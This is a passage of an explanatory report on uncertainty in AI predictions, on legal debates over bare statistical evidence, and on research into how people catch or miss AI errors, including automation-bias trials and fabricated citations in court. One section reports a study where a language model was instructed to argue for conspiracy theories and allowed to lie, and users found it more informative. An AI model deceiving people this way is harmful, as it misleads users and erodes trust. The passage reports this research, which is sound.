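If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a model probability of at least 0.15. For the animal photograph with probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the set contains cat and dog. For a photograph with a probability of 0.97 for cat, it contains only cat.

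The guarantee follows from counting. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the method as a way to get more out of an existing predictor rather than a new way to predict.

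The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. A hospital that calculates its cut-off from last year's patients loses the guarantee if this year's patients are different or if it uses a new scanner.

Even when cases are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 80% of patients have a common form of a disease and 20% have a rare form. The prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 97.5% of patients with the common form but only 60% of those with the rare form. Overall coverage is 90%, but a doctor who tells a patient with the rare form that the set is 90% reliable overstates its reliability by 30 percentage points.

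*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 90% for every possible patient record only by returning every possible answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) likewise reports that such a guarantee is impossible for arbitrary continuous data. When records contain exact measurements, hardly any two are identical, so past cases cannot rule out that a new record is an exception. A hospital can calculate a separate cut-off for each group it names in advance, such as patients over 70, but the guarantee then holds only on average within that group.

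Average coverage can also hide a higher error rate in the cases that look easiest. If half the sets contain one answer, which is correct 84% of the time, and the rest contain several answers, which include the correct one 96% of the time, coverage is again 90%. But people are most likely to act without further checks on the single-answer sets, which are less reliable.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for language models, it matters which set or error a guarantee covers. A guarantee that at least one of ten sampled answers is right is much weaker than a guarantee about the answer the user sees.

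Coverage also doesn't reflect how bad each mistake would be. With a cut-off of 0.85, the set for the growth with a 95% probability of being benign would contain only "benign", even though a biopsy has the lower expected loss. A doctor who read the set as a list of the possibilities worth acting on would skip the biopsy. Some methods limit other kinds of loss, but someone still has to specify how bad each mistake would be.

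### Is a high probability enough to act against a person?

Courts can apply the expected-loss rule to verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the condition for convicting as:

P(guilty) / (1 − P(guilty)) > (cost of convicting an innocent person) / (cost of acquitting a guilty one)

If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt has to exceed 90% to justify a conviction. In a civil case where both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which fits the usual civil standard of "more probable than not". But in some cases a verdict against the defendant still seems wrong even though the probability is above the threshold.

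The best-known example comes from Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can say whether a spectator called A paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501, so the organisers should win a lawsuit against A. By the same reasoning, they should win against every other spectator and could collect 1,000 admission fees, although only 501 people owe one.

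People remain uncomfortable even when the probability is higher. In a variant by Charles Nesson, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty. Under the 9-to-1 weighting, where a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, convicting all 100 is as bad as 9 wrongful acquittals, while acquitting them all produces 99. Yet most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on this evidence alone.

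Cohen blamed the use of ordinary probability, in which the two sides' chances must add up to 1. The organisers' 0.501 leaves A with 0.499, as if the two sides were dividing a fixed amount of merit, even though neither has offered any evidence about A. Cohen proposed comparing the strength of each side's case instead.

Defenders of ordinary probability can make a similar distinction with the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. The count of spectators would be almost the same whether or not A paid, so some scholars put the ratio at 1, meaning the count is no evidence against A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others calculate a ratio well above 1 under plausible assumptions.

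### What statistics seem to lack

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argued that the missing element is a causal connection. In her example, a taxi causes an accident in a town where Red Cab operates six out of ten taxis. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain the testimony. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such link to the accident. Other statistics can have such a link. An employer's intention to discriminate could explain both an unusual racial mix among its staff and its refusal to hire a particular applicant.

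Thomson thought that a just verdict needs evidence that, if it is what it seems, guarantees the conclusion. A jury that convicts a man because he fired 95 of the 100 pellets, one of which killed the victim, is merely lucky if he did fire the fatal one. In the same way, if someone holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery, a friend can be 95% sure that they will lose but does not know it, even if they do lose. Thomson did not claim that causal evidence makes guilt more probable, and she accepted that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics. Critics reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. She answered that a jury can be more or less sure that its evidence provides the guarantee, and can use statistics to judge how sure to be.

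Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, describe the difference in terms of sensitivity, meaning whether the court would have reached another conclusion if the facts had been different. They compare a witness who is right about 70% of the time with the fact that one company owns 70% of the buses. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said so, but the ownership figures would have been the same.

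Unlike Thomson, Enoch and colleagues deny that this is a good enough reason for courts to reject statistics. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their own children. One requires courts to know that a defendant is guilty before convicting, while the other has no such requirement but convicts fewer innocent people. They think preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism.

Their own argument is about incentives. Suppose John is deciding whether to pay at a stadium where 98% of the crowd has not paid. If courts convict on that figure, he faces conviction whether or not he pays, so the law gives him no reason to pay. If they rely on a camera at the fence, paying protects him. This is a stronger reason not to convict on statistics than discomfort about luck, but it applies to fewer cases. They acknowledge that some crimes would happen only if the person deciding committed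 them, so no statistics about the crime would exist in advance.

Other explanations appeal to respect. *Statistical evidence and individual litigants* discusses Zuckerman's view that such verdicts impose a form of corporate liability in a system committed to individual justice, and Wasserman's view that they disregard a person's autonomy. A more practical explanation is that having only statistics suggests a poor investigation, so the court should lower its estimate. That may be right in the bus company case, but in the prison yard case there is nothing left to investigate.

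### Courts rely on probability anyway

These explanations assume that courts do reject bare statistics. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, say that judges and scholars often treat such evidence as inadmissible. Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, reply that US law has no general rule against it and instead requires that evidence be reliable. The 1945 Massachusetts case behind the bus examples is weak support for such a rule because, as Thomson notes, the evidence included no statistics, only the fact that the defendant had the sole franchise for a bus line on that street.

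DNA is the most common counterexample. Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, argues that a DNA match is statistical evidence because its weight depends on how rare the profile is. Several US appeal courts have upheld convictions in which a match was the only evidence of identity. This refutes a blanket ban on probability but not the theories above. If the defendant had not been at the scene, his DNA would probably not have been there either, so a match passes the sensitivity test and has the causal link that Thomson wanted.

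Two other examples from Allen and Smiciklas are harder for those theories to explain. US mail fraud requires proof that someone used the mail, and courts have accepted evidence that an office normally posts its letters. That evidence would be the same if the letter in question had been delivered by hand. In 1995, a federal appeals court ruled in a drug lawsuit that studies could prove causation only if the drug more than doubled the risk. If 10 in 10,000 children have a birth defect without the drug and 25 in 10,000 with it, then about 15 of every 25 cases among exposed children are due to the drug. Each exposed child with the defect therefore has a 60% probability of having been harmed by the drug, although nothing shows which 15 were.

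Ross concludes that bare statistics are sometimes enough. He rejects some uses, such as convicting a woman because women commit most thefts of a certain kind, since doing this repeatedly would oppress a whole group. But he thinks many philosophers wrongly apply standards for personal belief to courts. Someone who hears about the prison yard can simply believe that a prisoner is very probably guilty, but a court has to convict or acquit.

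In *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Shaviro suggests that statistics may simply make the risk of error more visible. If juries convicted 100 people in separate trials on testimony that was 99% reliable, about one would be innocent, as in the prison yard, but nobody would have a figure to object to. Visibility cannot be the only difference, though. The incentive argument still applies because, unlike the prison statistic, the testimony would depend on what each defendant did.

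Rejecting statistics can also harm people. Ross's *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* argues this using cases of pharmaceutical and industrial negligence. When several companies sold the same dangerous drug and no record shows whose product caused the harm, demanding individual evidence leaves the injured person without compensation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. California's Supreme Court let her claim go ahead, with each manufacturer's liability based on its share of the market.

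This compromise is possible with damages but not with a guilty verdict. At the rodeo, it would mean charging each spectator 50.1% of the admission fee. The organisers would collect exactly the 501 fees they were owed, but nearly half of that money would come from the 499 people who had already paid.

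## How well do people catch AI errors?

Sending a doubtful case to a person helps only if that person notices when the system's answer is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. It is hard to measure because someone who accepts a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. Experimenters therefore compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive right advice or none.

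### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. A team led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences registered the trial in April, two months before it began (AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?*, 2025). All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

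Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, look at a recommendation from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

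| Measure | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The second group's scores combine cases with good and bad advice, so they understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If this group did as well as the first on its three cases without planted errors, it got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with them, since 76.1% is halfway between 90.5% and 61.7%. On that assumption, getting wrong advice instead of right advice lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, so the drop among those who did may have been closer to 41 points. Even so, the doctors probably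 got most of the diagnoses right in the cases with planted errors.

Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the trial is good evidence that wrong advice caused the lower scores. It cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, because both groups had it. The gap between their scores combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the help from right ones. If the doctors would have got 80% of the diagnoses right alone, then with the figures above, ChatGPT would improve their accuracy as long as fewer than about 36% of its recommendations were wrong. If they would have got 88% right alone, the limit would be about 9%.

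Planted errors also differ from natural ones. A model's own mistakes may be concentrated in cases that doctors find hard too, which would make them harder to catch than errors a researcher adds to an ordinary case. But some natural mistakes are absurd and easier to catch. Half of the second group's cases had an error, probably far more than doctors would tolerate in a product they used every day.

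An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did include a baseline without AI. Hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure, using chest X-rays and other records, and were right 73% of the time by themselves. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this to 61.7%, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports, while predictions from a normal model raised it by only about three points. When the biased model's predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, too small an improvement to rule out chance. The explanations highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, so clinicians could in principle have noticed that the model was relying on the wrong parts, but few seem to have done so.

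### Fluent answers on unfamiliar subjects

Doctors can at least compare the advice with their own knowledge. People who ask a chatbot about something unfamiliar often have little to judge the answer by except how it sounds.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested an extreme case in five experiments with 3,132 people, using six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People who saw wrong advice from an AI gave the right answer about a third as often as people without it, but were more than twice as confident, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian news report *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. They had some reason to follow the advice, since hardly anyone remembers such details and an AI might well know them. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure of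 an answer have less reason to look it up.

Liao and Sundar found that people also trusted a chatbot more when its style was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Sundar's explanation is that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question. Developers can add this style to any answer, so it is not evidence that the answer is true.

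Falsehoods can make a better impression than the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and the version arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive. People who had talked to the version arguing for the conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative, and came away with more trust in AI.

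Some results from the same experiments are encouraging. Large changes of belief were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the true arguments greatly improved what they wrote, while the false ones had little effect. The false arguments were meant to mislead, so the results show how badly an answer that seems helpful can mislead people, but not how often this happens when a model makes an unintentional error.

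### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason people miss AI errors is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees becomes the starting point for their own. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before looking at the X-ray is likely to look for signs of pneumonia, and a patient with heart failure may have enough of them for the diagnosis to seem right. Language models make this mistake easier to make because they supply reasons along with the answer. The doctor ends up judging whether the reasons make sense instead of working out the diagnosis, and can accept a wrong answer that is plausibly explained.

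Time pressure adds to the problem because checking takes much longer than reading. A lawyer can read a sentence with a citation in ten seconds but may need ten minutes to find the case and check that it supports the sentence. At that rate, checking a document with 30 citations would take five hours. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, which many hospital doctors would consider generous. In an editorial about the X-ray experiment, a team led by Rohan Khera of Yale University wrote that the usual time pressures would probably make such errors worse.

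The trial's registry entry on MedPath lists other likely causes, including fatigue, financial incentives to work quickly and diffusion of responsibility, where each person assumes someone else has checked. These were reasons for doing the trial, not results. The trial did not vary the doctors' workload or pay, so it cannot show how much each cause matters.

Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reviewers' objections are also more likely to be mistaken when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer spots 80% of wrong answers but also objects to 5% of right ones. If half of a system's answers are wrong, 94% of the reviewer's objections are justified, but that falls to about 25% if only 2% of the answers are wrong. After finding that three out of four of their objections were mistaken, many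 reviewers would start to trust the system over their own doubts. They would usually be right to, but they would stop catching the few errors that the review is meant to catch.

Reviewers can therefore cancel part of a system's improvement by missing a larger share of its errors. If the share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 2% while the reviewer's miss rate rises from 20% to 60%, the share of answers that are wrong and get past the reviewer falls from 2% to 1.2%. The system makes 80% fewer errors, but only 40% fewer get past the reviewer.

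The last mechanism, loss of practice, works over months or years. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, lists it as one of two main reasons why teams of doctors and AI do worse than expected. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using records from four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were not assigned at random, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. But if the cause was a loss of skill, doctors may become less able each year to catch the AI's errors, even in hospitals that rely on them to do so.

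### Fabricated cases in court

The best-documented examples of people missing AI errors outside the laboratory come from courts. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers and people representing themselves have included these fake decisions in legal documents.

The most famous ruling is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in June 2023. Two lawyers had used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, the lawyers stood by the citations when the other side and the court questioned them, and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had also written these copies, which contained more false citations.

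Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, citing their "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". He punished them for failing to check and then refusing to admit the mistake, not for using ChatGPT. Their attempt at proof was also obviously flawed, because text from ChatGPT cannot confirm other text from ChatGPT.

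A second reviewer does not always catch an error. In October 2026 England's High Court ruled on a decision to prosecute a boy for something he had allegedly done at age 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) recounts the events from the judgment. On 21 April a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue the case, and her written record cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal ruling three times. Six days later the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision to continue. The CPS sent the record to the boy's lawyers on 7 October, and they found the error before the hearing on 20 October.

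The prosecutor said she had meant a real case from 15 years earlier. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the mistake had not changed the outcome. The Guardian understood that the false citation came from an AI answer in an internet search. The CPS already required a person to check AI output, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026) in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес.

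The CPS had made a similar mistake earlier in the year, while opposing two appeals against extradition to Romania in *Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiova* (Solicitors Journal, *Tobosaru v Romania*). Its first written response cited two invented decisions, and a junior barrister then repeated them in another document. The court had the citations in front of it when it considered whether to allow the appeals to proceed, but nobody noticed that the decisions were invented, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026). The judge accepted the CPS's apology, but Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* quotes him warning that such an error might have had "serious consequences" in other circumstances.

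People can also miss an error after someone has pointed it out. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court that a brief contained invented quotations and false descriptions of what the cited cases had decided. The other side's lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. Anyone can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it says what a brief claims.

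The problem also occurs outside the courts. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government about automated welfare penalties, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, but no one at the firm or the government department noticed before it went online in July. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors partly because the report credited a legal scholar whose work he knew with a book he had never heard of. Deloitte agreed in October to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the corrected version disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o.

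### Why the number of cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, who teaches at two universities in Paris, started a database of AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 to find out whether they were a real problem for the courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin has concluded that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

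The 2,334 cases support neither that conclusion nor a more alarming one, because calculating a rate also requires the number of documents written with AI and the share of false material that courts notice and mention in a decision. If people have filed a million such documents and courts record half of those that contain false material, 2,334 cases would mean that about 0.5% of the documents contain it. If people have filed only 100,000 and courts record one faulty document in 20, the figure would be about 47%. The true figure is probably much closer to 0.5%, but the database cannot show that.

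With a few exceptions, Charlotin counts a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so an error that the other side noticed and the lawyer quietly withdrew would not appear. One entry can cover many errors. The one for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten invented cases and seven real ones that the lawyers misrepresented.

Comparisons between countries are unreliable for a similar reason. The software company Vaquill AI reports that the United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October 2026, or 68%. Charlotin says his coverage is especially good there because court records are easier to get. The barrister Matthew Lee maintains a separate British register of 101 confirmed or probable cases. He thinks there may be far more, because lower courts do not publish many of their decisions.

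The trend is a little more informative. Charlotin recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools, which is plausible because the newest models guess much less. But cases can take a while to reach the database. It grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions dated from before October. The figures for recent quarters will therefore probably rise. A shift from invented cases to false descriptions of real ones would also lower the count, because courts are less likely to notice false descriptions.

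The database provides even less evidence of how well lawyers check AI output. According to Hicks, most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so no lawyer reviewed those documents.

Testing a system on a fixed set of questions does give an error rate, because the researchers know how many answers they checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though the tools could search real legal documents. That range describes how often errors reach the lawyer. Measuring how many of them the lawyer then misses requires an experiment with known errors, like the one in Pakistan, or a full check of a random sample of filings.

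### When adding a person lowers accuracy

People also reject good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The doctors with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis* notes that GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access could have gained up to 18 points instead of two. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the researchers had written GPT-4's instructions carefully and the doctors had received no training in how to use it.

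In the Pakistan trial, by contrast, doctors followed the AI too readily. Both results would follow if doctors found it hard to tell good advice from bad. They would accept a wrong recommendation that sounded plausible and reject a right one that conflicted with their first impression. Medical Economics calls such rejection algorithm aversion and reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found it. It can persist after people learn that the algorithm is more accurate than they are, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

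The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 106 experiments measuring the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A company claiming that its product improves doctors' accuracy and a critic claiming that doctors worsen the AI's results could therefore both cite this paper correctly.

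Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower accuracy when the AI was better. In a test on photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Adding a person also did more harm in tasks that required a decision than in tasks such as writing, where the combination often did well.

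Nearly all of these experiments predate current language models, because the search for studies ended in June 2023. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies with a similar result, in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. As AI systems improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task, and a review step that once raised accuracy may start to lower it even if the procedure stays the same.

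Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study the output of many computer models, including one from Google DeepMind, before they issue the official forecast. Through 6 September of the 2026 season, DeepMind's model alone predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts did, by up to 30% at five days ahead, as Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). The two were about equal at predicting storm strength. On this record, copying the model's track would have given more accurate five-day forecasts than combining it with other models and expert judgement.

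This covers only part of one season, and one season has few storms. The forecasters also have aims besides accuracy. Officials use the predicted track to decide whom to evacuate, so forecasters avoid moving it back and forth every six hours, which can make an individual forecast less accurate. They also could not have known in June that this model would do so well. Someone who always follows last year's best model will sometimes follow one that was lucky.

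### What makes an override worthwhile

An override improves accuracy when the person is more likely to be right than the system in the cases where the two disagree. This can be much harder than it sounds. Suppose an AI is right in 92% of cases and a doctor in 74%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in about 681 and both are wrong in about 21. Only the AI is right in about 239, and only the doctor in about 59. If the doctor sees the AI's answer and must choose between the two answers, accuracy depends on how selectively the doctor overrides.

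| What the doctor does | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 920 |
| Overrides in 60% of the 59 cases and 10% of the 239 | 932 |
| Overrides in 60% of the 59 cases and 20% of the 239 | 908 |
| Tosses a coin whenever the two disagree | 830 |
| Always keeps their own answer | 740 |

The doctor catches the same number of AI errors in the second and third rows, so whether the review helps or harms depends on how often the doctor rejects a right answer. Cases where only the AI is right are four times as common here as cases where only the doctor is right. To improve on the AI, the doctor must therefore be more than four times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right. If the accuracies were reversed, with the doctor at 92% and the AI at 74%, even a doctor who always ignored the AI would beat it by 18 points.

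The figure of 59 assumes that the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. If both tend to find the same cases hard, the doctor alone will be right in fewer than 59 cases, and a review will help less. A highly accurate AI can still be worth checking if the doctor would rarely make the same mistakes, such as recommending a walk to the car wash.

The best reason to override a model's answer is information the model didn't have. A doctor who has examined the patient may know about a symptom that is missing from the record, and a hurricane forecaster may have readings from an aircraft that reached the storm after the model started its run. In such cases, the model's past accuracy is a poor guide to whether its current answer is right. A feeling that the answer looks odd is a much weaker reason to override it, particularly in a task where the person's intuition has been less accurate than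 the model.

For the same reason, the court cases are a good argument for looking things up but a poor one for trusting human judgement over AI. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have caught the errors by searching a legal database for six case names, without having better intuition about aviation law than ChatGPT. Someone who searches a complete database and doesn't find the cited case is almost certainly right to delete the citation, however accurate the AI usually is.

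## What makes a check on AI output reliable?

Searching a legal database exposes an invented case in a brief because the database's contents do not depend on the brief. Rereading the brief is a much weaker check because real and invented cases look alike in the text.

Bayes' rule shows how much independent evidence can matter. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are right. Someone who only rereads them might accept 99% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a 91% chance of being right, barely above the original 90%. Someone who looks up independent evidence might accept 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a 99% chance of being right. The second person rejects a few more right answers, but those can be rechecked.

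Besides independent evidence, a reliable check needs a reviewer with the expertise to judge that evidence, enough time to do so, and the authority to reject the answer. Someone without legal training can confirm that a case exists but may not be able to tell whether it supports the argument. A lawyer with 20 minutes cannot complete citation checks that take five hours. A nurse who notices a wrong dose can't protect the patient if only an absent manager can change it. Time also matters because, according to the review article *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

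Sometimes the best evidence is a new measurement. If a blood sample was contaminated, every doctor and every model that reads the result will start from the same wrong number, and only a new sample can correct it. If the laboratory's machine caused the error, the new sample has to be tested on a different one.

### Opening the cited source

Many chatbots now link their answers to sources. This makes checking quicker, but the system that wrote the answer also chose the evidence.

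In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use such links. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Each of 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and they could change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

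The table covers the 219 decisions in which either CORA or the doctor's first answer was right, but not both.

| What the doctor should have done | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to CORA's right answer | Did so in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | Did so in 17 of 50 cases (34%) |
| Keep their own right answer | Did so in 8 of 23 cases (35%) | Did so in 23 of 25 cases (92%) |

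When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A source can be accurate but not apply to the patient, as when a guideline recommends a cream for rosacea and the patient has a different rash. But the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it.

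In the same data, missing support was a poor reason to reject CORA, which was right in 50 of the 75 cases where no source seemed to support it. The doctors were right in 141 of the 219 cases. They would have been right in 146 if they had switched to CORA's answer whenever a source seemed to support it and otherwise kept their own, and in 171 if they had always accepted CORA's answer. Across all 736 decisions, CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, five percentage points more than the doctors who used it.

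Opening the source is still worthwhile. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when the majority saw support and 66% of the time when they did not. But checking the source is more useful for finding answers that need more work than for settling whether an answer is right. The next step is to look for evidence the system did not select, including evidence for other possible answers.

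### Judging the case first

A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may anchor on it. However, the best direct test found no clear benefit from having doctors reach their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 meant to work as a diagnostic partner. It analysed a case, listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. Seventy American doctors worked on up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them.

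Doctors averaged 75% without the AI, 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI went first. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference smaller than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

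This result does not show that anchoring is harmless. The AI averaged 87% on its own, and nobody had planted errors in its answers, so its influence usually improved doctors' answers. The same influence from a much less accurate system would lower scores. Having doctors answer first also leaves a record of what the AI changed, which a hospital doesn't get if it always shows the AI's view first. In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

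Anchoring affected the AI too. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. The model was sometimes influenced despite instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor could mistake this repetition for independent confirmation. It is safer to give the AI only the facts of the case, in a new conversation, and compare the two opinions afterwards.

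Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, whose doctors gained almost nothing from ordinary access to GPT-4. Everett's team credits the structured workflow for the improvement. This is plausible but not certain, because only 8% of their doctors were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The doctors who answered first also got a second look at each case, so some of their gain may have come from reconsidering. The trial can't rule this out because no group took a second look without AI.

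### Warning the reviewer about a particular answer

A general reminder that AI makes mistakes does not identify which recommendation a doctor should doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

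One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for each recommendation, with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three models. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, these were to be Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was rating its own advice.

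Under the registration, the light is red when the average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green when all three models are 100% confident, and orange for anything in between. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 95%, 80% and 65% would average 80% and produce a red light.

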